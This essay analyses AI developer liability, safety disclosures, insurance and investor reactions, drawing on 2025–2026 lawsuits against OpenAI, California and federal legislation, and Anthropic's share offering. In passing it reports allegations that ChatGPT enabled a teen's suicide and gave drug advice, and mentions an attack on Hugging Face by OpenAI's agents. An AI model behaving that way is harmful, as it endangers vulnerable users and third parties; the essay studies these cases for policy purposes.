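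To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, have unusually direct evidence. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*, they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs and began to do so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. Because the same user was asking the same kind of question, the change of model looks like the reason the answers changed. OpenAI replied that the version he used is no longer available. Outsiders therefore can't test it again, which makes saved logs and test results published at the time more valuable.

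An attack that involves several parties is much harder for a court to assess. Suppose a criminal uses B's model to find a flaw in hospital software and sells the details to a second criminal, who uses other tools to write ransomware. A third group uses the ransomware on a hospital that had ignored a security update, and patients die.

Even if the families learn that B's model was involved, they must show that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose attacks like this succeed 3 percent of the time without the model and 5 percent with it. Three of every five successful attacks that used the model would then have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one of them is 40 percent. Civil courts require "more likely than not", so the families lose, and B pays nothing even though its model made the difference in two of every five successful attacks. If attackers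 without the model succeeded only 2 percent of the time, the chance would be 60 percent and the families could recover everything. B would then pay for all the successful attacks that used its model, including the two in five that would have succeeded without it.

Developers can measure something close to this ratio in uplift tests, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. A published ratio would help a court far more than a statement that a model gives "significant" uplift. Evidence about A's safeguards also matters in a case against B, because if the first criminal could have got the same help from A's model, taking B's away would have changed nothing.

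The families must then show that the link isn't too remote. A later criminal's deliberate act can relieve an earlier party of liability, unless that party should have foreseen it. In the Florida shooting, only one person came between the model and the victims, and OpenAI still contests the point. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told the court chatbots aren't liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information. Kierans and colleagues would borrow a principle from nuclear power, where operators are liable for harm done by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. B's published assessment of cyber misuse would support that argument. But the principle suits a small number of guarded sites, and a court might not extend it to a service with hundreds of millions of users.

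Reddy proposes statutory presumptions, which would require courts to assume a causal link unless the defendant disproves it. Once the families showed that the criminal had used B's model for a necessary step, B would have to prove that the attack would have happened anyway. B would lose the doubtful cases, but it has the logs and the uplift tests, so the burden would fall on the party best able to investigate. California has taken a smaller step. The Nelson complaint cites a state law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, B could still blame the three criminals and the hospital.

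### Disclosures in the cases of 2025 and 2026

Matthew and Maria Raine have made the fullest use of published safety documents. They sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, draws on several of OpenAI's publications.

One is the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI had published less than three weeks earlier. The complaint infers from it that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on instructions for self-harm in those tests, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI retested it with conversations of several turns, which is how people use it. Another is a blog post from the day the Raines sued, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

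The lawyers also compared versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Under guidelines from 2022, the model had to refuse requests for content promoting self-harm. Under the May 2024 version, it had to offer support and crisis resources and not quit the conversation. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. Without needing discovery, his parents could compare these dates with Adam's use, which the complaint says grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

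The lower score suggests that GPT-4o was weakest in long conversations, which it was good at sustaining. But OpenAI published the score more than a year after releasing the model, so it shows what the company could have measured in May 2024, not what it knew then. The February rules also still said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. These are all allegations that no court has yet tested at trial.

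Other plaintiffs treat publications more like promises. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI does what it once said it would, including spending 20 percent of its resources on safety research. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. His motion cites the company's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack and Sam Altman's calls for a slower pace, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. He calls this a rare request that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". The tone is mocking, but the motion uses a company's admission of danger as a reason for a court to restrain it.

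Courts have said little about what developers disclose. The most important early ruling came in 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her suit against Character.AI over her child's death. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech. The ruling opened a way to sue, but it didn't rest on safety disclosures.

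In the OpenAI cases, the rulings up to November 2026 were mostly procedural. *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (Legal Newsline) reports that a federal judge let two suits over one murder-suicide continue side by side because one concerned harm to the user and the other harm to his mother. On 25 November, after the plaintiffs had amended the Florida State suits, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). None of these rulings decided whether a system card or a safety framework can show negligence. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat strict product liability claims. Negligence applies to services too, so the disclosures would still matter if OpenAI won that argument.

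The harms in these cases are also much smaller in scale than a $1 billion loss. Of eight California suits described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five each concern the death of one user. OpenAI had also published the documents that most helped the Raines before California's disclosure law took effect, and a company that regrets publishing such documents can publish fewer of them.

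### Whether candour is punished

OpenAI produced the 73.5 percent score by building a more realistic test for GPT-5 and running it on the older model as well. If it had skipped the comparison, the Raines would have had less evidence. The objection to relying on courts is that a developer may prefer not to run such tests, because what it learns and writes down can be used against it.

Suppose B suspects that its model has a flaw that creates the 2 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, and that fixing it would cost $10 million a year. If B never tests for the flaw, victims have a 30 percent chance of proving negligence after a disaster. If B tests, finds the flaw and ignores it, that chance rises to 90 percent. If B fixes the flaw, it has taken the care it owed. B's expected annual cost depends on how courts treat the test.

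| B's choice | Courts may use test results | Courts may not use test results | Courts treat failure to test as negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $6 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Tests and fixes | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tests and ignores the result | $18 million | $6 million | $18 million |

Under the first rule, B's cheapest choice is not to test, even though the fix would prevent $18 million of expected harm. The objection is therefore partly right, but the problem in the example is that B faces little liability if it doesn't test. Reducing its liability for what it learns from testing wouldn't solve that. If courts ignored test results, B might run the test but would have no reason to fix what it found.

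The same problem could affect individual directors. David Sacks suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors cover over a safety issue reported under the White House accord, according to Hindustan Times (October 2026). A director who faced paying for his own defence would take such a report seriously. The 308-word accord asks leading labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

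A director's willingness to receive a report would depend on when insurers refused to pay. If they refused only when directors had ignored a report, he could protect himself by having the problem fixed. If they refused whenever a report existed, he would be safer if nobody wrote one, and the accord lets each company design its own internal monitoring. Staff may already be reluctant to speak. Days after the signing, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and they posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". The newspaper's account does not connect that fear with lawsuits or insurance, but the accord depends on people in the researchers' position.

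The law could require testing. B would then fix the flaw, because the fix costs $10 million and ignoring the test result has an expected cost of $18 million. But the law would have to specify the test well, since GPT-4o's two scores show how much a developer can gain by choosing an easier one.

Limited evidentiary protection is more useful to a developer that fixes the problems it finds. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, since a defendant might otherwise leave the hazard in place. Many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation behind the repair, but a legislature could extend it to test reports if the developer fixed the problem promptly. In the example, B would still prefer not to test, because the fix costs more than B expects to pay if it stays ignorant. The protection would matter more where repairs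 are cheap and the developer mainly worries about being sued for harm the old version already caused. Immunity from the whole lawsuit in return for disclosure would be a much broader protection.

Records may also help the defendant. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation of a company's governance could greatly reduce its liability. The study reports what these professionals expected, not actual verdicts, and their view applies most plausibly to companies whose records show problems getting fixed.

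The last reply is to hold developers liable for wilful ignorance, as in the table's final column. B then saves $8 million a year by testing and fixing. Testing and fixing would still be cheaper for B if victims of an untested model won just over half the time, because not testing would then cost B more than $10 million. Negligence law already partly does this. In the complaint, Doe accuses OpenAI of serving users it "knew or should have known" were dangerous. In a 1973 asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers have a duty to test their products and keep up with what experts know.

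A court still has to decide what developer B should have known, and other developers' disclosures can help. If developer A has published the results of testing its model in long conversations, B will find it hard to explain why it tested its own model only with single questions. If neither has published anything, the plaintiff must persuade a jury that the whole industry was careless.

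## Whether disclosure strengthens liability or stands in for it

Two policies are complements if each does more when the other is present, and substitutes if each does less. If H is the expected harm that a set of policies prevents in a year, disclosure and liability are complements when

H(both) − H(liability alone) > H(disclosure alone) − H(neither)

and substitutes when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what disclosure adds where developers are already liable, and the right side is what it adds where they are not.

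Legislators can also adopt disclosure to avoid imposing liability, which makes it a political substitute even when the two policies are economic complements. In that case, forgoing liability also makes the disclosure less valuable.

### Three versions of developer B

As before, B's $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss would prevent $18 million of expected harm a year. The table shows how much B itself would save each year by buying the safeguard, ignoring the insurer's expenses and capital. B buys it if the saving is more than $10 million.

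| Policies in force | B fully insured | B uninsured, proof uncertain | B uninsured, certain to lose in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Disclosure alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Liability alone | $0 | $5.4 million | $18 million |
| Both | $18 million | $16.2 million | $18 million |

With disclosure alone, everyone can read how dangerous B's model is, but B doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes. If B is liable and fully insured but the insurer can't tell B from A, buying the safeguard doesn't lower B's premium. With both disclosure and liability, the safeguard cuts the premium from $20 million to $2 million, so B buys it. Disclosure and liability are therefore complements, because disclosure prevents $18 million of harm when B is liable and none when it isn't.

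In the middle column, liability is strict, so victims have to prove only that B's model caused the loss. Their chance of proving it is 30 percent without published information and 90 percent with it. Disclosure therefore triples what B saves by preventing the loss, which makes the saving larger than the cost of the safeguard. B buys the safeguard once the chance of proof passes about 56 percent, so in this example a disclosure law changes B's decision only if it raises the chance past that point. An increase from 30 to 50 percent would not be enough, and B would already have bought the safeguard before an increase from 60 to 90 percent.

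Disclosure adds nothing in the last column, because a developer that knows its own risk, can pay the damages and is sure to lose in court already has reason to act. Few developers fit that description for a $1 billion loss, since they may not know their risk and their victims may never trace the harm to a model. A rich developer whose users keep chat logs comes closer. Disclosure laws also add less when a developer is insured and its insurer can inspect it privately.

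The two policies could even be substitutes. Suppose B would lose $12 million a year in profit from customers who left after reading about its weak safeguards. Either disclosure or liability that B was certain to face would then be enough to make it act, and adding the other would prevent no further harm.

### Disclosure as a political compromise

California's choice of SB 53 over SB 1047 looks like political substitution, but the state still has both disclosure and liability, so it isn't in the table's second row. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, and the $1 million cap in SB 53 limits the state's penalty, not the damages a jury may award. Liability is weaker than the supporters of SB 1047 wanted. If B resembles the middle column, better evidence could achieve some of what new liability rules would have.

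Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect, according to *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* by lockestep1776, a pseudonymous blogger who favours a national AI standard. xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later the governor signed a replacement that dropped the duty of care and the risk assessments but kept disclosure and recordkeeping. The replacement had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The episode suggests that legislatures fall back on disclosure when a stricter bill runs into trouble. The original act dealt with AI used in decisions such as hiring, so the episode is better evidence about how legislatures bargain than about catastrophic losses.

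Relying on the insurance market can also crowd out disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the United States could have started requiring companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data. They add that this information would have strengthened cyber insurance. Their account therefore supports treating reporting and insurance as complements, although they welcome California's shift away from liability.

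A legislature can require disclosure and expand liability together. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require frontier developers to report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, and would let private plaintiffs sue over defective design and failure to warn, according to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Loring, 2026). In October 2026, two Democrats proposed the two approaches separately. One released a House draft to make suing AI developers easier, and on the same day the other, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for catastrophic risk, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If Congress passed only the framework, it would be choosing disclosure without expanded liability, as California did.

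### When liability works and when regulation does

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, because each firm can choose the precautions that suit it. It also costs less to run, since courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape suit because the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.

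Developers of frontier AI know their models better than any agency does, which favours liability over regulation. But two problems with liability favour regulation. The worst losses could exceed developers' assets, and a harm that passes through several criminals before it reaches a hospital is hard to trace.

Disclosure rules are a light form of regulation. They apply before any harm occurs but leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. They help liability mainly by making developers less likely to escape suit, but they do not make developers better able to pay damages. They also inform regulators, which weakens one of Shavell's reasons for preferring liability, because an agency that has read a developer's test results can write a better rule for that developer. Disclosure may therefore strengthen the case for direct regulation as much as it strengthens tort law, though Schwarcz and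 Wolff warn that regulators, like insurers, find it hard to know which safeguards to require.

Shavell favoured using both, with regulation as a minimum and liability on top. He argued that compliance should not release a firm from liability, because if it did, no firm would do more than the rules required. Suppose a regulator makes B buy the $10 million safeguard, which leaves an expected loss of $2 million a year. B's engineers know of another safeguard, unknown to the regulator, that costs $500,000 and would halve that loss. B will buy this second safeguard if it is still liable and likely to lose in court, but not if compliance makes B immune.

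### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from lawsuits if the firm meets a stated standard. Weil applies Shavell's objection to AI developers. Under the proposals he criticises, developers would choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were under pressure to be lenient because issuers of securities could shop around for ratings.

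SB 53 offers no such bargain, and a developer that complies with it can still lose a private suit. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have offered one. Under that version, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, private organisations would certify a developer's "heightened care" and compliance with best practices. Certified developers would have gained a shield from tort liability. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but Governor Newsom signed a version without the shield on 9 September.

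The final law makes audits voluntary. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The meaning of that phrase is unsettled, and the example of B shows how it could affect whether a company buys a safeguard. If an audit lowered the victims' chance of winning from 90 to 70 percent, buying the safeguard would still save B $12.6 million, so B would buy it. If the audit lowered the chance to 50 percent, the saving would be $9 million, and B would pay for the audit but not the safeguard.

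B might well pass the audit without the safeguard. A mid-2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, but Mondaq describes the signed laws as covering the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. However, a companion act, AB 1405, requires each audit report to cover the remedies for any deficiencies found and requires auditors to keep their reports for at least ten years. A plaintiff who obtained a report showing that B had ignored a deficiency would have a stronger case than if B had never had an audit. California's audits could therefore help either side, as evidence ordinarily can, and they fall far short of giving companies immunity.

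Weil reports that Connecticut's pilot programme also gives companies only partial protection in court. The protection comes from certificates issued by up to five organisations that the state can approve.

The case for a real liability shield rests partly on the speed and expertise of private verifiers. Dean Ball, the non-profit Fathom and Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of "regulatory markets", all argue that such verifiers can understand the technology better than legislators and update standards faster. Ball's version and Fathom's original bill added protection from lawsuits. A voluntary scheme needs some reward, or few companies will join.

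But the reward is worth little unless liability is already a serious threat. With a 30 percent chance of losing, B expects to pay $6 million a year in damages, so it wouldn't spend $10 million on a safeguard to avoid them. Above 56 percent, it would buy the safeguard with or without a shield. The shield changes its decision only between 50 and 56 percent. Immunity could be worth more if it also covered smaller suits. If those cost B $5 million a year to defend and settle, the whole shield would be worth $11 million even at a 30 percent chance of losing, and B would accept the deal, but only because people with smaller claims would lose their right to sue.

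A liability shield can also outlast the reasons for it. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) give the example of Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They credit the law with helping to create the modern internet but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. Thirty years later, courts are beginning to get around the law by treating addictive design as a product defect. Schonander and MacCarthy want Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products.

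### Federal pre-emption

Congress could remove liability more completely than any state safe harbour. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption), and most tort law is state law. If a federal statute replaced the states' disclosure rules with rules that revealed as much, and left state tort law alone, B would stay in the table's bottom row. If the statute required disclosure but displaced tort law, B would move to the second row and have no reason to buy the safeguard.

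The leading House proposal began as a 269-page draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI systems, though they could still regulate how people use them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that speakers at a Washington conference on 1 December still disagreed about the three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", while the head of a technology trade group wanted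 one consistent national standard.

A ban on state rules about building models might also apply to a jury verdict that faults how B trained one, depending on the ban's wording. The Institute for Law & AI cites the 1978 act that deregulated American airlines, which stopped states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left their laws on airlines' liability for damage unaffected. A ban on every state law about aeroplanes would have gone much further.

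Even a clause that preserves tort suits may not stop federal law from blocking them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Under the federal safety statute, complying with a federal standard didn't exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still blocked the suit. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have taken that choice away. A federal agency's decision that a model is safe enough to release might create a similar conflict, but a pure disclosure rule is unlikely to, because B can publish its test results and also add a safeguard.

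Views on pre-emption don't divide neatly between supporters and opponents of regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (2026) that a federal framework could do good, but insists that it must override state laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, replies in effect that companies want to escape ordinary law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she says their demands include pre-emption, a regulator only for AI and immunity from laws against collusion.

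### Amodei's position

Anthropic gave critics like Teachout some support for their argument in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Those laws produce much of the evidence that plaintiffs and insurers could use. Anthropic said that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

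Its chief executive took a different position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and a pace of development tied to safety. The Greek news site Infocom reports that he wants these rules to supplement existing tort liability, so that companies would remain liable even when they complied, and to set a minimum that states may exceed.

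This is close to Shavell's recommendation, and it is a notable position for a company that would benefit from a shield from liability. But it is only an outline, and it commits Anthropic to little until Congress writes a bill. The wording of that bill would matter a great deal. Amodei's proposal would let the authorities hold back a model whose safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities, and a developer whose model they cleared could cite *Geier* to argue that a state jury may not second-guess the decision. To keep the liability that Amodei reportedly wants, the statute would have to state that clearance is a minimum requirement and does not settle whether the developer was careful.

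### Warnings

A developer can also use its disclosures to shift blame to its customers. In the statement of intended uses that SB 53 requires, B could write that its model isn't suitable for hospital networks, then argue that a hospital that used it anyway caused its own loss. California's AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it still lets them present evidence about foreseeability, causation and the "comparative fault" of others, according to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. If a hospital lost $2.5 million and a jury put 40 percent of the fault on the hospital, B would owe $1.5 million without having made the model any safer.

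Sometimes the customer should bear part of the loss, because it can prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer can. But suppose B could remove the defect for all 400 hospitals for $2 million, while each hospital could protect itself with a backup system for $20,000 a year. A warning that shifted the whole loss to the hospitals would lead them to spend $8 million a year on backups instead. American product law partly guards against this. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which many courts follow, a warning generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer one.

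Developers can shift the loss by contract even where a warning can't, and they already do so by capping what they owe customers. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026) reports that Blackburn's March 2026 draft would make such terms unenforceable if they limited liability unreasonably. The draft would also make a developer and a business using its model jointly liable when both had contributed to a harm. An injured patient could then collect the full amount from B even if the hospital had ignored B's warning, which the patient had no chance to read.

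## How investors and customers respond to disclosed AI risk

Investors and customers can make a developer pay for risk without a lawsuit or an insurance policy. If investors value a developer's shares less, it raises less money from each share it sells, and if customers leave, it loses revenue. Both groups can act within hours of a disclosure, but each mostly considers the risks it would bear itself.

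### How a risk enters a share price

A company's shares are claims on its future profits. In the simplest model, the company is worth

V = D / (r − g)

where D is the profit that shareholders expect next year, g the yearly rate at which they expect it to grow, and r the yearly return they require for holding the shares. Suppose investors expect developer B to earn $10 billion next year, with profits growing by 5 percent a year, and require a return of 10 percent. B is then worth $200 billion.

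Disclosed danger can lower D. If investors learn that B has a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, they subtract $20 million from its expected annual profit. If that expected cost grows as fast as the business, B's value falls by $400 million, or 0.2 percent. Disclosed danger can also raise r. If investors start to require a return of 11 percent, B's value falls to about $167 billion, a loss of 17 percent.

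The second effect is much larger, but investors don't demand a higher return for every danger. Someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies is barely affected when one of them loses a lawsuit. In standard finance theory, a risk raises r only if it would hurt many of those companies at once. An accident that led governments to restrict every AI developer might do that, but a claim over one attack on a hospital doesn't. Moreira Tomei and colleagues use a formula in which any extra uncertainty about a company lowers its value. That formula suits a founder or a venture fund with much of its money in B better than it suits a pension fund.

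Harm to outsiders affects D only if B pays for it. If victims would win 40 percent of the time, investors subtract $8 million a year instead of $20 million, and B's value falls by $160 million. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested.

Large funds have some reason to care about the rest of the harm, because they also own shares in the companies that B's model might damage. A fund with 5 percent of every listed company would bear 5 percent of those companies' losses. If B spent $10 million a year on a safeguard that saved the other companies $18 million, the fund would gain $400,000 a year. That is a small reward for campaigning to change how B trains its models. The fund would also gain nothing from preventing deaths that cost no listed company any money.

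Analysts who assessed Anthropic before its shares went on sale in November 2026 mostly asked what could hurt its profits. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes called rogue AI an operational risk that grows as models get more autonomy, and said it could affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, expected the share price to include a risk premium because Anthropic depends on a few suppliers of computing power. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), some investors could value the shares at a discount because of this. In that case, a legal commitment to caution would make capital more expensive, the opposite of what advocates of disclosure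 hope for.

### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing what could go wrong. Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to describe risk factors, while SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, used 38 pages, according to an Associated Press report carried by Mint. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to evaluate them, and that they might take harmful actions at scale without human involvement.

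Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of unusual danger. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warnings journalists quoted from Anthropic's filing give no probabilities or dollar amounts. An investor could learn from them that Anthropic takes a danger seriously, but not whether to subtract 1 percent or 20 percent from the share price.

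The filing repeatedly links harm to the world with harm to the business. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not involved. If so, some of the cost of B's carelessness would fall on A's shareholders. Investors who read about B's weak safeguards might sell both companies' shares, which would do little to reward A for being safer. But A would have a commercial reason to want stricter rules for B.

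### What the share sale can and cannot show

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but on 18 November it set the price at $83. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), a report by NPR, which receives funding from Anthropic. The sale raised $81 billion, the most in history. Hürriyet Daily News puts the earlier record, set by SpaceX, at about $75 billion.

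The share price alone can't show how likely investors thought a disaster was, because it also depends on what they thought a share would be worth without one. An investor who expected a share to be worth $84 without a disaster, and saw a 1 percent chance of losing everything, would pay about $83. So would an investor who expected it to be worth $92 and saw a 10 percent chance.

A change in price at the moment of disclosure would be more informative, but Anthropic had no public share price when it filed the prospectus. Most of the dangers it described were also already public, so anyone considering the shares in November had probably heard of them. In September an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and one of his colleagues had put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. These warnings drew enough attention that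 Semafor published a spoof prospectus, *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), on 10 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also published his first essay on slowing down that month.

The 17 percent gain on the first day is also weak evidence of enthusiasm. American share offerings since 1980 have gained an average of between 15 and 20 percent on their first day, according to Ritter's long-running data, because companies and their banks tend to set the price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares.

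The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had also fallen more than 11 percent since early October. The chip maker Nvidia had lost its chief executive, investors feared that AI spending would never pay for itself, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made tighter regulation more likely. Any of these could have caused a fall in Anthropic's shares over the following days.

Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 on 24 November and reached $73.85 the next day, then rose 65 percent in eight days to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A typical estimate of AI risk can hardly have changed that much in about a week. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) describes investors as still working out how to value the company. Until they agree more closely on its profits, a modest adjustment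 for AI risk won't be visible in the share price.

### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. He said the company would use the time to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

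Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 percent at the market open. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent. At first sight, investors seem to have rewarded caution.

Other AI shares also rose. Alphabet gained more than 7 percent and the cloud company CoreWeave almost 9 percent, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45 percent, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the market's rise would explain about 3 percentage points of their gain and leave 13 unexplained. But the shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, far too few to establish how they normally moved.

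At least three other things could explain part of the remainder. Anthropic joined a widely followed MSCI share index at the close of trading that day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Over half of the day's gain came after the opening, which is consistent with index buying but doesn't prove it. Unconfirmed rumours had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and traders expected a cybersecurity announcement. A German investor guide, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), suggests that investors may have thought a cautious company would fare better with regulators, but says outsiders can't tell which factor was decisive.

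The delay may also have cost Anthropic too little to matter to investors. If every future profit arrived six weeks late and investors required a 10 percent annual return, the company's value would fall by about 1 percent. The larger danger would be losing customers to a competitor with a newer model. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, did not expect a material effect on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delay, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). The episode is reasonable evidence that a developer can announce a short pause without its shares collapsing. It is weak evidence that investors pay more for shares in safer developers, and it does not show how they would react to a year-long pause.

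### No measured reaction to the 2026 incidents

Economists usually measure the effect of news on shares with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that from what happened on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their usual return when the market doesn't move. If B has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero, its shares should fall 3 percent when the market falls 2 percent. If they fall 5 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent.

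There appears to be no published event study of the summer's AI incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until November. A researcher could study the share prices of listed companies that own parts of them, but the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a technology company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion. If an incident cut the developer's value by 10 percent, the owner would lose $20 billion, or about 0.7 percent of its own value. Shares in large technology companies often move more than that on a day without news.

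Private fundraising gives cruder evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its plans to list shares after the Hugging Face attack. By 1 December the company was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having earlier sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The lower valuation is weak evidence that investors were reacting to the attack, because the cut of about 11 percent was roughly what the Nasdaq had lost between early October and Anthropic's listing, and the Financial Times report that MarketWatch summarised attributed investors' doubts to OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash.

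### What happened when factories published their pollution

A better test of whether disclosure moves share prices comes from pollution reporting. A 1986 federal law required American manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton compared the share prices of 436 publicly traded companies in the data with the prices predicted from the market's movements. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value on the day the figures came out, and those that reported more chemicals tended to lose more.

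In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is probably the best historical evidence that public information can make investors discipline a company over harm to outsiders. It doesn't prove that the falling share prices caused the cuts, because the same companies were also likely to face angry neighbours and bad press.

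The pollution figures were more useful to investors than AI risk disclosures are, for several reasons. Companies reported pounds of named chemicals, so investors could rank the companies. Federal law already made polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, so a high figure predicted future bills. The figures were also new information, whereas Anthropic's warnings were not. If each developer published the rate at which attacks get past its safeguards, measured with the same test, investors would have something much closer to the 1989 figures.

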